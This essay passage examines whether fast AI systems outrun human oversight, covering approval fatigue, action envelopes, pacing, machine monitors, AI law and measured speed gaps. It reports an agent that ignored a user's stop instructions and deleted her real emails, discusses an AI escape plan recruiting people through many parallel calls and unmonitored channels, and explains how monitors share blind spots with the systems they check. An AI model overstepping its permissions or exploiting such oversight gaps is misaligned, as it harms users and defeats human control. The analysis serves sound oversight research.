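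Making many calls at once is a strong reply to the claim that people would slow the machine down, as long as the machine can use almost anyone. If one person in a thousand would agree to help, a thousand simultaneous 20-minute calls would find about one helper in 20 minutes. Parallel calls don't help when the machine needs a particular official who takes a week to decide. They also create witnesses. If one listener in a thousand reports a strange call, 10,000 calls produce about ten reports. The reader who had asked for a concrete plan still thought this one relied on too many people and left too much unexplained. A supporter of the idea granted that doing it in secret would require unmonitored channels.

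### Adoption, and those who can skip it

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the view that slow steps will limit AI. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. In his slides, Narayanan divides this process into four stages: a new capability, a product built on it, early use, and the adaptation of organisations and rules. According to Prospect, they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because systems that work well in ordinary situations keep failing in unusual ones, as happened with self-driving cars.

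Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that making a tool available does not mean people will use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. The number rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model for them, so the delay here was partly due to product design. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology has already made faster, so those parts are seldom the ones that hold the job back.

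*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts would not show that AI is like past technologies, because the impacts may be gradual only at first.

A more serious difficulty is that many of these delays apply only to people who follow the rules. A hospital that wants to use an AI system must train its staff, protect its patients and satisfy its insurers, but someone who wants to attack the hospital needn't do any of this. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how well society prepares.

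Amodei made a similar distinction when he spoke to Douthat. He said that an AI system that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars and build its own automated factories, and that he meant a limit on how fast AI could improve human society humanely. So although slow approval of new drugs is good evidence that medicine will change slowly, it is poor evidence of how long a harmful plan would take.

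### Work that is wholly digital

A fast system could also choose tasks with few slow steps. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that AI research is such a task, because researchers at the leading laboratories can do their whole job on a computer. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. Breaking into computer networks is also largely digital.

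If AI systems could design better AI systems, which then designed better ones, a fast thinker might make a lot of progress before it needed a laboratory or a factory. But it would still have to wait for new models to train, and experiments on large models use scarce computing power. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists these obstacles, concludes that none is decisive, and suggests that progress in AI software might become perhaps ten times faster. That would be an enormous change, but much smaller than the speed multiples in the stories about escape.

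Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The concession matters because their argument is strongest where a system has to be deployed in the world, and AI research may need very little deployment.

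### Competition to remove people

Human steps differ from bacterial growth in that an organisation can decide to drop them. A general form of Amdahl's law in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives each stage its own speed-up:

S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Here each *w* is a stage's share of the original time and each *s* is how many times faster that stage becomes. Suppose the 10 slow days in the earlier project consist of 6 days waiting for human approval and 4 days for a laboratory test. Before the machine arrived, dropping the approvals would have saved 6 days in 100, which few managers would think worth the risk. Once the thinking is 1,000 times faster, dropping them cuts the project from 10.09 days to 4.09 and raises the overall speedup from about 10 times to about 24 times.

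As the machine gets faster, people take up a larger share of the time the work still takes, and a competitor gains more by leaving them out. One of Critch's readers made the same point, saying that the dependence on slow human action seemed more worrying than reassuring, because AI systems that could work around people would have an advantage over those that couldn't, and so would people who handed over more of their decisions.

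People face real pressure to work faster, but they don't always give in to it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, despite the obvious drawbacks. They also cite a survey of American doctors in which the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Doctors can be sued for malpractice and are bound by professional codes, so they have reasons to keep a step that a faster rival might drop. The human step is much more likely to be dropped where the person who saves the time doesn't bear the consequences of mistakes.

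### How long the slow steps last, and who is watching

Both sides can accept Amdahl's law. They disagree about how much of a dangerous undertaking has to pass through slow steps, and about whether people would notice the undertaking during those steps. The second question matters as much as the first, because a month's delay protects nobody if people see nothing unusual during that month.

A simple model shows how the two combine. Suppose a plan involves *W* days of unavoidable waiting, and that on each day people have an independent chance *q* of noticing it in time to stop it. The chance that it goes unnoticed is

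(1 − q)^W

If a plan has a 5% chance of being noticed each day, it escapes notice about 60% of the time when it needs 10 days of waiting, and about 5% of the time when it needs 60. If the daily chance is only 0.5%, the 60-day plan escapes notice 74% of the time. The formula doesn't include the speed multiple, so a faster thinker gains only if it uses its extra thought to find a plan that needs less waiting or looks more ordinary.

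Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker with a biological weapon must obtain materials, get access to special equipment and have practical skill that is hard to learn from text, so a biological attack has a large *W*. Screening orders for synthetic DNA raises *q* at one of those steps. A plan that runs entirely on computers may have a *W* of minutes, in which case watching more closely helps little.

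## The view that people can govern a faster machine before and after it acts

People who can't keep up with a machine can still decide beforehand what it may do and check afterwards what it did. Cloudflare's defence works roughly like this. People chose in advance what the software should treat as an attack and how it may respond, and nobody approves each block. On this view, the second premise of the argument from speed wrongly assumes that people control a machine only by watching it run and stepping in.

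Someone who holds this view can accept Wiener's point that people often step in too late. The evidence suggests that supervisors do even worse than measured reaction times imply, since the volunteers in Rotorua knew that a signal would come within two seconds, while a supervisor may wait all day for one.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators overlooked submarines after a while on watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, built a test and published the results in 1948. Each person sat alone for two hours in front of a blank dial with a pointer that jumped forward once a second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped twice as far, and the person had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28% in each half hour after that. The double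 jumps were easy to see, but people struggled to keep paying attention to a dial on which almost nothing happened. Someone supervising a dependable machine has much the same job, with far fewer signals to catch.

The driver of a partly automated car has to take control as well as notice the need to. In 2017 the researchers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported a simulator experiment in which 26 people rode in a car that drove itself along a motorway and sometimes asked them to take back control. There was no emergency, so they could take their time. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 when they had been reading. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds, 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 26 seconds.

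Drivers can respond faster when they must. Christian Gold and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle ahead. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Hick found a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy in his experiments with lamps and keys.

People also tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who had to watch a set of gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automatic aid that announced when a gauge needed attention, and the experimenters made it miss a few events. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, about 65% of responses followed it, even though the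 gauges showed it was wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites an error rate of around 55% for professional pilots in similar tests.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervision also weakens the skills it requires. They draw on the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as an automatic system does more, and so are least prepared on the rare occasions when they are needed. The World Economic Forum article gives a hypothetical but plausible example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may become less able to notice what a contract has left out.

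### People who approve an agent's requests

Much of the recent evidence comes from software developers, whose agents often ask permission before they change a file or run a command. The machine waits for human approval, so the person needn't be quick.

Permission requests work less well than that suggests, because many people don't read them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use such agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Few people like to call themselves careless, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower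 than reported.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

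Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than a developer at work. But the stakes were equally low throughout, so they don't explain why people got worse as sessions went on. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automatic alternative.

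Many users turn off approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it even more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't show what would happen to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

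People review some requests better than others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of its requests for single actions, but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. The higher figure suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because users may reject a plan just because they wanted something else.

### Sixty-four hours of reading

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer soon runs out of time. A count from an attack on computer networks gives an idea of the scale: 7,677 actions in a day. At 30 seconds each,

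7,677 × 30 seconds = 230,310 seconds ≈ 64 hours.

That is eight people reading for eight hours each without a break. If the actions come evenly through the day, a new one arrives about every 11 seconds. In the first hour, 320 arrive and one reviewer gets through 120, so 200 are left waiting and the reviewer is 100 minutes behind.

At two seconds per action, the total falls to a little over four hours. But at Zheng and Meister's reading rates, a person reads only 56 to 90 characters in two seconds, about one line of text.

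An organisation could hire eight reviewers if a system were important enough, but they would save no time if each action had to wait for the result of the previous one.

Reading the actions might also achieve little. If 8 of the 7,677 actions were dangerous and reviewers did as well as Anthropic's testers did on average, they would stop about one. At the rate the testers reached after 50 requests, the reviewers would probably stop none.

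### Deciding in advance what the machine may do

Alternatively, people can approve a set of actions once, before the machine starts. This set, called an action envelope, has limits, and a particular person or organisation is accountable for it. The machine may take any action inside the envelope without further approval. Separate software blocks any other action or holds it until a person decides, and keeps a record that people audit afterwards.

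The envelope for the defender that locked out its own operators could have let it block any outside address for up to ten minutes, and at most 100 new addresses an hour, but never touch the operators' accounts or the hospital's connections. The defender would still have responded in a twentieth of a second. But the operators would have kept their access even if it mistook them for intruders, because it could not have closed their accounts.

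The limit on numbers matters as much as the list of permitted actions. The damage a machine does before people notice is roughly

damage = actions per hour × harm per action × hours until someone notices.

A faster machine raises the first term, but a cap limits it, so further speed no longer worsens the worst case. If the defender goes wrong and nobody notices for three hours, it blocks 300 legitimate addresses for ten minutes each, whether it thinks at human speed or a million times faster.

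An envelope works best when mistakes are small and people can undo them completely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists five things to consider before letting a machine act alone: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how little time there is, how easily someone can verify the action, and how exposed the system is to an opponent trying to mislead it. Often, people can reverse an action only for a limited time. Unblocking an online shop after ten minutes restores it almost as it was, but by then a patient whose ambulance call failed to get through may be beyond help.

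Developers already set rough limits on what an agent may do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant permission if the agent would only read files, 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full control of the computer.

The audit afterwards has no deadline, so reviewers can take a sample. One person who reads for eight hours gets through 960 of the 7,677 actions, or one in eight. A single harmful action has only a 12.5% chance of being in the sample. If the same fault causes 20 harmful actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

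1 − (1 − 0.125)²⁰ ≈ 93%.

Auditing therefore works well for finding repeated bad behaviour but poorly for finding a single disastrous action, which is another reason to keep irreversible actions outside the envelope.

The boundary has to be separate from the machine's own judgement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and ignored her instructions to stop. It could do this because she had given it only a request. Enforcing a boundary is also hard. Yan built a program that sorted 120 software tools by what they do, such as deleting or spending, to apply a user's rules to them. In a simulated test of rules that banned a category outright, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

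Yan then tested whether ordinary people would draw useful boundaries. 113 people with no software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Their task required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved each action. Another had an AI model that allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. A third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

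| | Person approves each action | Model allows or asks | Person sets rules first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average requests to each person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of unwarranted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The group with rules did worst, though its difference from the second group was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence against envelopes, because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. They then approved 133 of the 199 unwarranted actions that reached them. The "allow" and "never" rules settled another 46 unwarranted actions and blocked 31 of them. The people who chose "never" may have been more cautious to begin with, so one can't credit the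 rules with all of the higher blocking rate. The experiment is much better evidence that people avoid drawing firm boundaries than of how firm boundaries perform.

Their reluctance is understandable, and it reflects the main drawback of an envelope, which is that someone has to foresee what the machine will meet. The machine keeps stopping to ask if the envelope is too narrow, but an envelope that is too wide permits things the people who wrote it never imagined. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the sequences of actions open to a flexible agent. Harmless actions can also combine to cause harm. For example, an agent that is allowed to read private documents and send messages can leak the documents without breaking either rule.

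### Making the machine wait at chosen points

People can choose when the machine stops for them instead of limiting what it does. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed, the amount of output per unit of time, from pace, how that speed varies over time. Deliberate pacing means letting the machine run at full speed through most of a job and making it wait before important decisions.

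In their example, an agent building a program picks an existing software component, then writes other parts that rely on it. If a developer first looks at the work when it's finished, replacing that component means redoing everything built on it. If the agent pauses after choosing the component but before building on it, the developer can replace it easily. Pausing too early is also wasteful, because the developer doesn't yet know enough to judge.

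A rough rule is that a pause is worth having if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* is the loss that an early correction avoids, and *c* is the cost of stopping. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the component is a bad choice, the reviewer would notice a bad choice half the time, and replacing it later would take 40 hours. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 hours, which easily justifies a 15-minute review. For a small edit with a 1% chance of being wrong, the same reviewer and half an hour to repair, the expected saving is nine seconds. A 30-second review costs more than that. Asking about every action therefore wastes attention on small edits that the reviewer could have spent on the component.

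Pacing suits work with a few important decisions that people can identify beforehand. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each could handle 96 in an eight-hour day, or one for every 80 of the 7,677 actions. The much higher rejection rate for plans than for single actions in Anthropic's records is some reason to think people would use such pauses well. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work partway through to confirming it at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch more errors that way. Reichel and colleagues base their proposal on 20 academic and popular sources about why people slow down software development. They plan to test it but have no results yet.

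Approving a plan also helps only if the machine follows it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight happened before the agent began, through settings and joint planning, as well as during and after its work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the developers in these interviews treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Setting limits on the agent's actions based on the approved plan would make that trust safer.

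The main drawback of pacing is lost time, because a faster machine forgoes more work while it waits. Pacing is also useless against an event as short as a 35-second network attack. In a contest, the other side may not wait. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, which covers national security, a human review step can make a response too slow against an attacker whose machines need no permission.

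The same article is equally critical of review that has become a formality, because it slows the machine down without making it safer. It recommends slowing the system or narrowing its scope until a person can properly review it, or else admitting that it acts alone and designing the controls for that. This is sensible, and the choice can vary by action within one system. A defender could block addresses at full speed but wait for a person before shutting down a server. A circuit breaker can also impose the wait automatically when something looks wrong, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges after a steep fall.

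### Machines that watch machines

A third answer is to have another machine check each action, because it can keep up and, unlike a person, doesn't get bored. This monitor compares each action the first machine proposes with what people have authorised, then allows it, blocks it or calls someone.

Anthropic gave its automatic check the same dangerous commands it had shown the 1,053 testers. The check blocked 937, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. In the invented day with eight dangerous actions, a monitor this good would let about one through. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker, because a model graded the sessions and different kinds of user may have chosen the two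 modes.

Anthropic's figures suggest that adding human review to the monitor would help little. The monitor missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. That is about 5%, compared with the 13.6% they caught overall, so the commands the monitor missed were also harder for people to catch. Together, the monitor and the testers would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, less than one percentage point more than the monitor alone.

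The same problem arises between two machines, where it may be worse. If a machine makes dangerous mistakes in 1% of cases and its monitor misses 10% of mistakes, one might expect 0.1% of cases to end in a mistake that nobody stops. That holds only if the two fail independently. Ghanem gives the general formula, which adds a term for how far the failures go together:

P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

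Here *b* is the chance that the first machine errs in a given situation, *t* is the chance that the monitor misses the error, E is the average over all situations, and Cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for the first machine also tend to be hard for the monitor.

Suppose that a tenth of situations are hard. The first machine errs in 10% of those and never in the others, or 1% overall. The monitor misses 91% of errors in hard situations and would miss 1% in easy ones, or 10% overall. The averages are the same as before, but all the dangerous errors now occur in hard situations, where the monitor stops only about one in eleven. Errors therefore escape in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.91% of all situations, about nine times the expected figure.

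Two AI models could easily share blind spots, since different companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites measurements by Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. He says it is still a hypothesis that the models that write, defend and attack software all fail together. He recommends measuring this by planting known errors and comparing how often the monitor misses them with how often it misses errors made by the machine it monitors. Using a different kind of monitor also helps. A simple program that checks whether a payment exceeds a fixed limit can't be persuaded to ignore the limit, but it can check only what someone has written as a rule.

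The monitor's drawback is that people need a reason to trust it, and they can't check each of its decisions for the same reason they couldn't check each of the first machine's. They can instead test it on planted errors and invite outsiders to attack it. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the share of artificial attacks that got past Anthropic's check fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Stronger attacks by outsiders might succeed more often. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes personally.

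Passing the alarm to a person can also fail, because the person may approve an action the monitor was right to flag. In Yan's experiment, the model correctly referred all seven unwarranted actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. A monitor that stops the machine on its own avoids this problem, but it is another fast machine whose mistakes take effect before anyone can object. Wrongly stopping the hospital's network defence could do as much damage as the defence itself.

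Ghanem leaves three jobs to people even when the checks are automatic: deciding what the system should do, taking responsibility for the result, and stopping everything if the checks may have failed. None of these requires a fast reaction to each action, but the last needs an off switch that the machines can't disable.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a place at a school, and the safety components of certain products. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

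Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article therefore requires that people be able to intervene, but for most systems it doesn't require them to approve each action.

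The one exception is for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in police and border work where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

A company could put a stop button on a system that finishes its work in 50 milliseconds, but nobody could press it in time. Such a button arguably wouldn't satisfy Article 14, which requires *effective* oversight in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. The company would presumably need an envelope or a pause instead, but courts have not yet settled how effective the oversight must be. According to the World Economic Forum article, a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when they should. Gardhouse and colleagues think the approach suits agents badly because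 agents are meant to work largely without people, and add that many agents won't count as high-risk.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and comes closer to requiring approval of individual decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. A bank can avoid the restriction by involving an employee, but regulators expect that employee to have the authority and knowledge to overrule the machine. The bank can also rely on exceptions, such as the customer's explicit consent, but the customer can then demand that a person review the decision.

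The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. Diplomats and campaigners often discuss these systems in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the phrase has no agreed definition and isn't part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective.

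The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require this judgement before each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and it permits such weapons after testing and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. Some weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them, so the procedure is lightest where people have the least time to react.

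The directive also requires something very like an action envelope. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or seek the operator's input before continuing. On the ship with two seconds to spare, the commander would exercise judgement before the radar detects anything, by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic, where it may fire and for how long.

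## How large the measured gap between machines and people is

The argument from speed supposes that a machine plans and acts *k* times as fast as a person, and *k* depends on the system, the task and the kind of speed measured. Trading programs win races against each other by a few millionths of a second. In a live game of Snake, a strong reasoning model scores almost nothing because the game carries on while the model works out its move.

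### Trading

When the price of a share moves on one exchange, prices that traders have posted elsewhere are briefly out of date. Trading programs race to buy or sell at the old price before the trader who posted it can withdraw it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Ordinary market records leave out orders that arrive too late, because they change nothing in the market. The exchange's message log includes these failed attempts, so it shows who raced and how late the losers were.

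The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), in which time light travels one to two kilometres through optical fibre. A human reaction takes about a quarter of a second, which is 25,000 to 50,000 times as long. Shares in the index of Britain's hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races each per day, about one a minute, and races made up about 22% of the trading volume in those shares.

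The 5 to 10 microseconds are the gap between two machines, not the response time of either, so they don't show that the programs are 50,000 times as fast as a person. The programs also have very little to work out. Aquilina and colleagues chose these races because the opportunity is so obvious that speed usually settles who gets it. In about 4% of races, though, the winning order arrived slightly after the first losing one and won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

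### Cars, drones and table tennis

The gap is much smaller for machines that compete with people at driving, flying or hitting a ball. Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI program that drives in the racing game Gran Turismo, beat a team of four of the world's best players in October 2021. It took about 23 to 30 milliseconds to receive an observation and compute a response, compared with its makers' figure of 200 to 250 milliseconds for professional athletes' reaction time. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its team reported in 2023 that it took 40 milliseconds on average from sensing to command, while expert pilots took 220. On these figures, the machines react roughly 5 to 11 times as fast as people.

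A machine can react faster than a person and still lose to one. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot with a delay of about 100 milliseconds, less than half of a person's. It beat every beginner but lost every match against advanced players. One of its weaknesses was very fast balls. If a ball is in the air for 250 milliseconds, a robot with that delay has 150 left to respond, enough time to send about seven commands at 50 a second.

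Two years later, Sony's robot Ace played nine professionals and beat eight of them. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-jointed arm designed for such matches, mounted on a base that slides in two directions. According to the paper, the ball often spends less than 250 milliseconds in the air between shots and can fly faster than 20 metres a second. At that speed it covers the length of a table in about 140 milliseconds, well under the 231 milliseconds that people in Rotorua needed to click a mouse. Professionals can still return such balls because they watch the opponent's swing and start to move before the ball leaves the bat. A machine with quicker reactions therefore gains less against an expert than the laboratory figures suggest.

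### How fast language models write

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word in English. On ordinary graphics processors, a large model typically produces a few dozen to a few hundred tokens a second. Specialised chips are faster. In November 2024 the chip company Cerebras reported 969 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that runs on Cerebras chips, and advertised more than 1,000 tokens a second.

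At 100 tokens a second a model writes about 75 words a second, and an expert typist writes 2. The model is therefore about 37 times as fast, which happens to lie within the range of 10 to 100 that Amodei expects for AI systems. But this is a throughput. How long someone waits for an answer also depends on how much the model writes before giving it:

waiting time ≈ number of tokens × time per token

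*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to measure time in tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of reasoning tokens before it answers. At 100 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens take 20 seconds. If a model writes 37 times as fast as a person but needs 37 times as many words to reach the same conclusion, its speed multiple for that piece of thinking is 1.

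The table sets the cases side by side.

| System and task | Machine | Person | What the figures measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading programs racing for an out-of-date price | Winner ahead by 5–10 microseconds | About 250 milliseconds to react | Margin between two machines; reaction time for the person |
| Gran Turismo Sophy, driving a simulated car | 23–30 milliseconds | 200–250 milliseconds | Delay before a response |
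| Swift, flying a racing drone | 40 milliseconds | 220 milliseconds | Delay before a response |
| Google DeepMind's robot of 2024, table tennis | About 100 milliseconds | About 230 milliseconds in a simple test | Delay before a response |
| Sony's Ace, table tennis | Beat 8 of 9 professionals | Faces the same ball, often under 250 milliseconds in flight | Time budget for each shot |
| Llama 3.1 405B on Cerebras chips, writing | About 730 words a second | 2 words a second for an expert typist | Throughput |

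None of the rows gives a speed multiple.

### Slowing the machine down to test its skill

When a fast machine beats a person, it may have played better or only acted faster. Researchers try to tell which by slowing the machine down and checking whether it still wins. They can delay what it observes or cap the number of actions it takes.

The best-known dispute over such limits concerns AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent, and responded after about 350 milliseconds, so DeepMind argued that it had won through better decisions. Critics replied that it acted much faster than its average in short bursts. In some battles it took more than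 1,500 actions a minute, all of them precise, whereas a human player's count includes many clicks that do nothing.

DeepMind had capped the program's rate of action, but over too long a window. The program could take up to 50 actions in any five seconds, an average of 600 a minute, so it could take all 50 in the one second that decided a battle, a rate of 3,000 a minute. DeepMind tightened the conditions for the version it published that October. AlphaStar then had to move a camera around the map as people do, and it could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, though one action could combine a unit, an order and a target. Under these limits, which Wünsch helped to set, the program still ranked above 99.8% of the game's ranked players. So most of its strength didn't depend on the bursts, although a high rank is less impressive than an unbeaten record against professionals.

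Sophy's makers tested the effect of delay by retraining the program with an extra 100, 200 or 250 milliseconds between what happened on the track and what the program observed. In all three cases it still set a lap time better than any human's. The car was alone on the track in these tests, which makes the delay easier to compensate for. At 200 kilometres an hour a car travels about 14 metres in 250 milliseconds, but the bend stays where it is, so a program that has learned to expect the delay can start to turn 14 metres earlier. A rival's swerve is harder to allow for. The result therefore shows that Sophy didn't need fast reactions to lap faster than any human, but it doesn't show whether Sophy needed them to beat people in a race.

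In 2018, Vlad Firoiu and colleagues held programs for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee to human reaction times and found that the performance of standard training methods dropped quickly. When they added a part that predicted how the game would look by the time an action took effect, the delayed program could compete with professionals again. People probably make a similar prediction when they return a fast serve.

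Later work can measure how much of a loss comes from each cause. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a small model to imitate a hand-written program in a version of the shooting game Doom that doesn't wait for its players. The model hit its targets less often than the program it had learned from. To find out why, they ran the program again, but made it send each request to the model's server, wait for the answer, throw the answer away and only then act on its own decision. This version waits as long as the model but decides as well as the original. If *a* is the share of shots that hit,

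*a*(program) − *a*(model) = [*a*(program) − *a*(waiting program)] + [*a*(waiting program) − *a*(model)]

The first bracket is the loss from waiting, and the second is the loss from worse decisions. On a Windows computer, across three studies, the loss from waiting was 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points and the loss from worse decisions was 6.3 to 8.6. On a Linux computer, the loss from waiting disappeared, but the loss from worse decisions was still 5.6 points. The model typically needed only 2 milliseconds, and the game advanced every 28.6, so most of the harmful delay came from the computer running the model. Reaction time therefore depends on the whole installation, and a figure for the model alone can be badly misleading.

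Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt on which each item reached a sorting gate after 400 milliseconds. Once the delay exceeded that time, the program's better decisions made no difference.

### Games that don't wait

Most tests of language models as agents pause the world while the model thinks. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench to measure how models perform when the world doesn't pause. It has 180 tasks, 30 for each of six types of game: the platform game Mario, Snake, Tetris, an obstacle run (Temple), steering and shooting along a river (River), and flapping a bird through gaps between pipes (Bird). Ten tasks of each type are for the final test, and the rest are for developing and choosing improvements. The model receives a written description of the game and picks from a list of legal actions. While it thinks, the game keeps running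 with the last action still in force.

The score is the share of a fixed target that the player reaches, from 0 to 100. In Snake the target is 85 pieces of food, and in Tetris it is 260 lines. A score of 100 doesn't always mean the player finished the game.

Pan and colleagues had two models play the same test tasks, both with the game paused during each response and with it running live. GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model that reasons before it answers, averaged about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a decision model that scores each available choice in a single pass and writes no reasoning, averaged about half a second.

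| Game | Sol, paused | Jev, paused | Sol, live | Jev, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mario | 48.20 | 29.31 | 6.20 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 39.65 | 0.12 | 14.98 |
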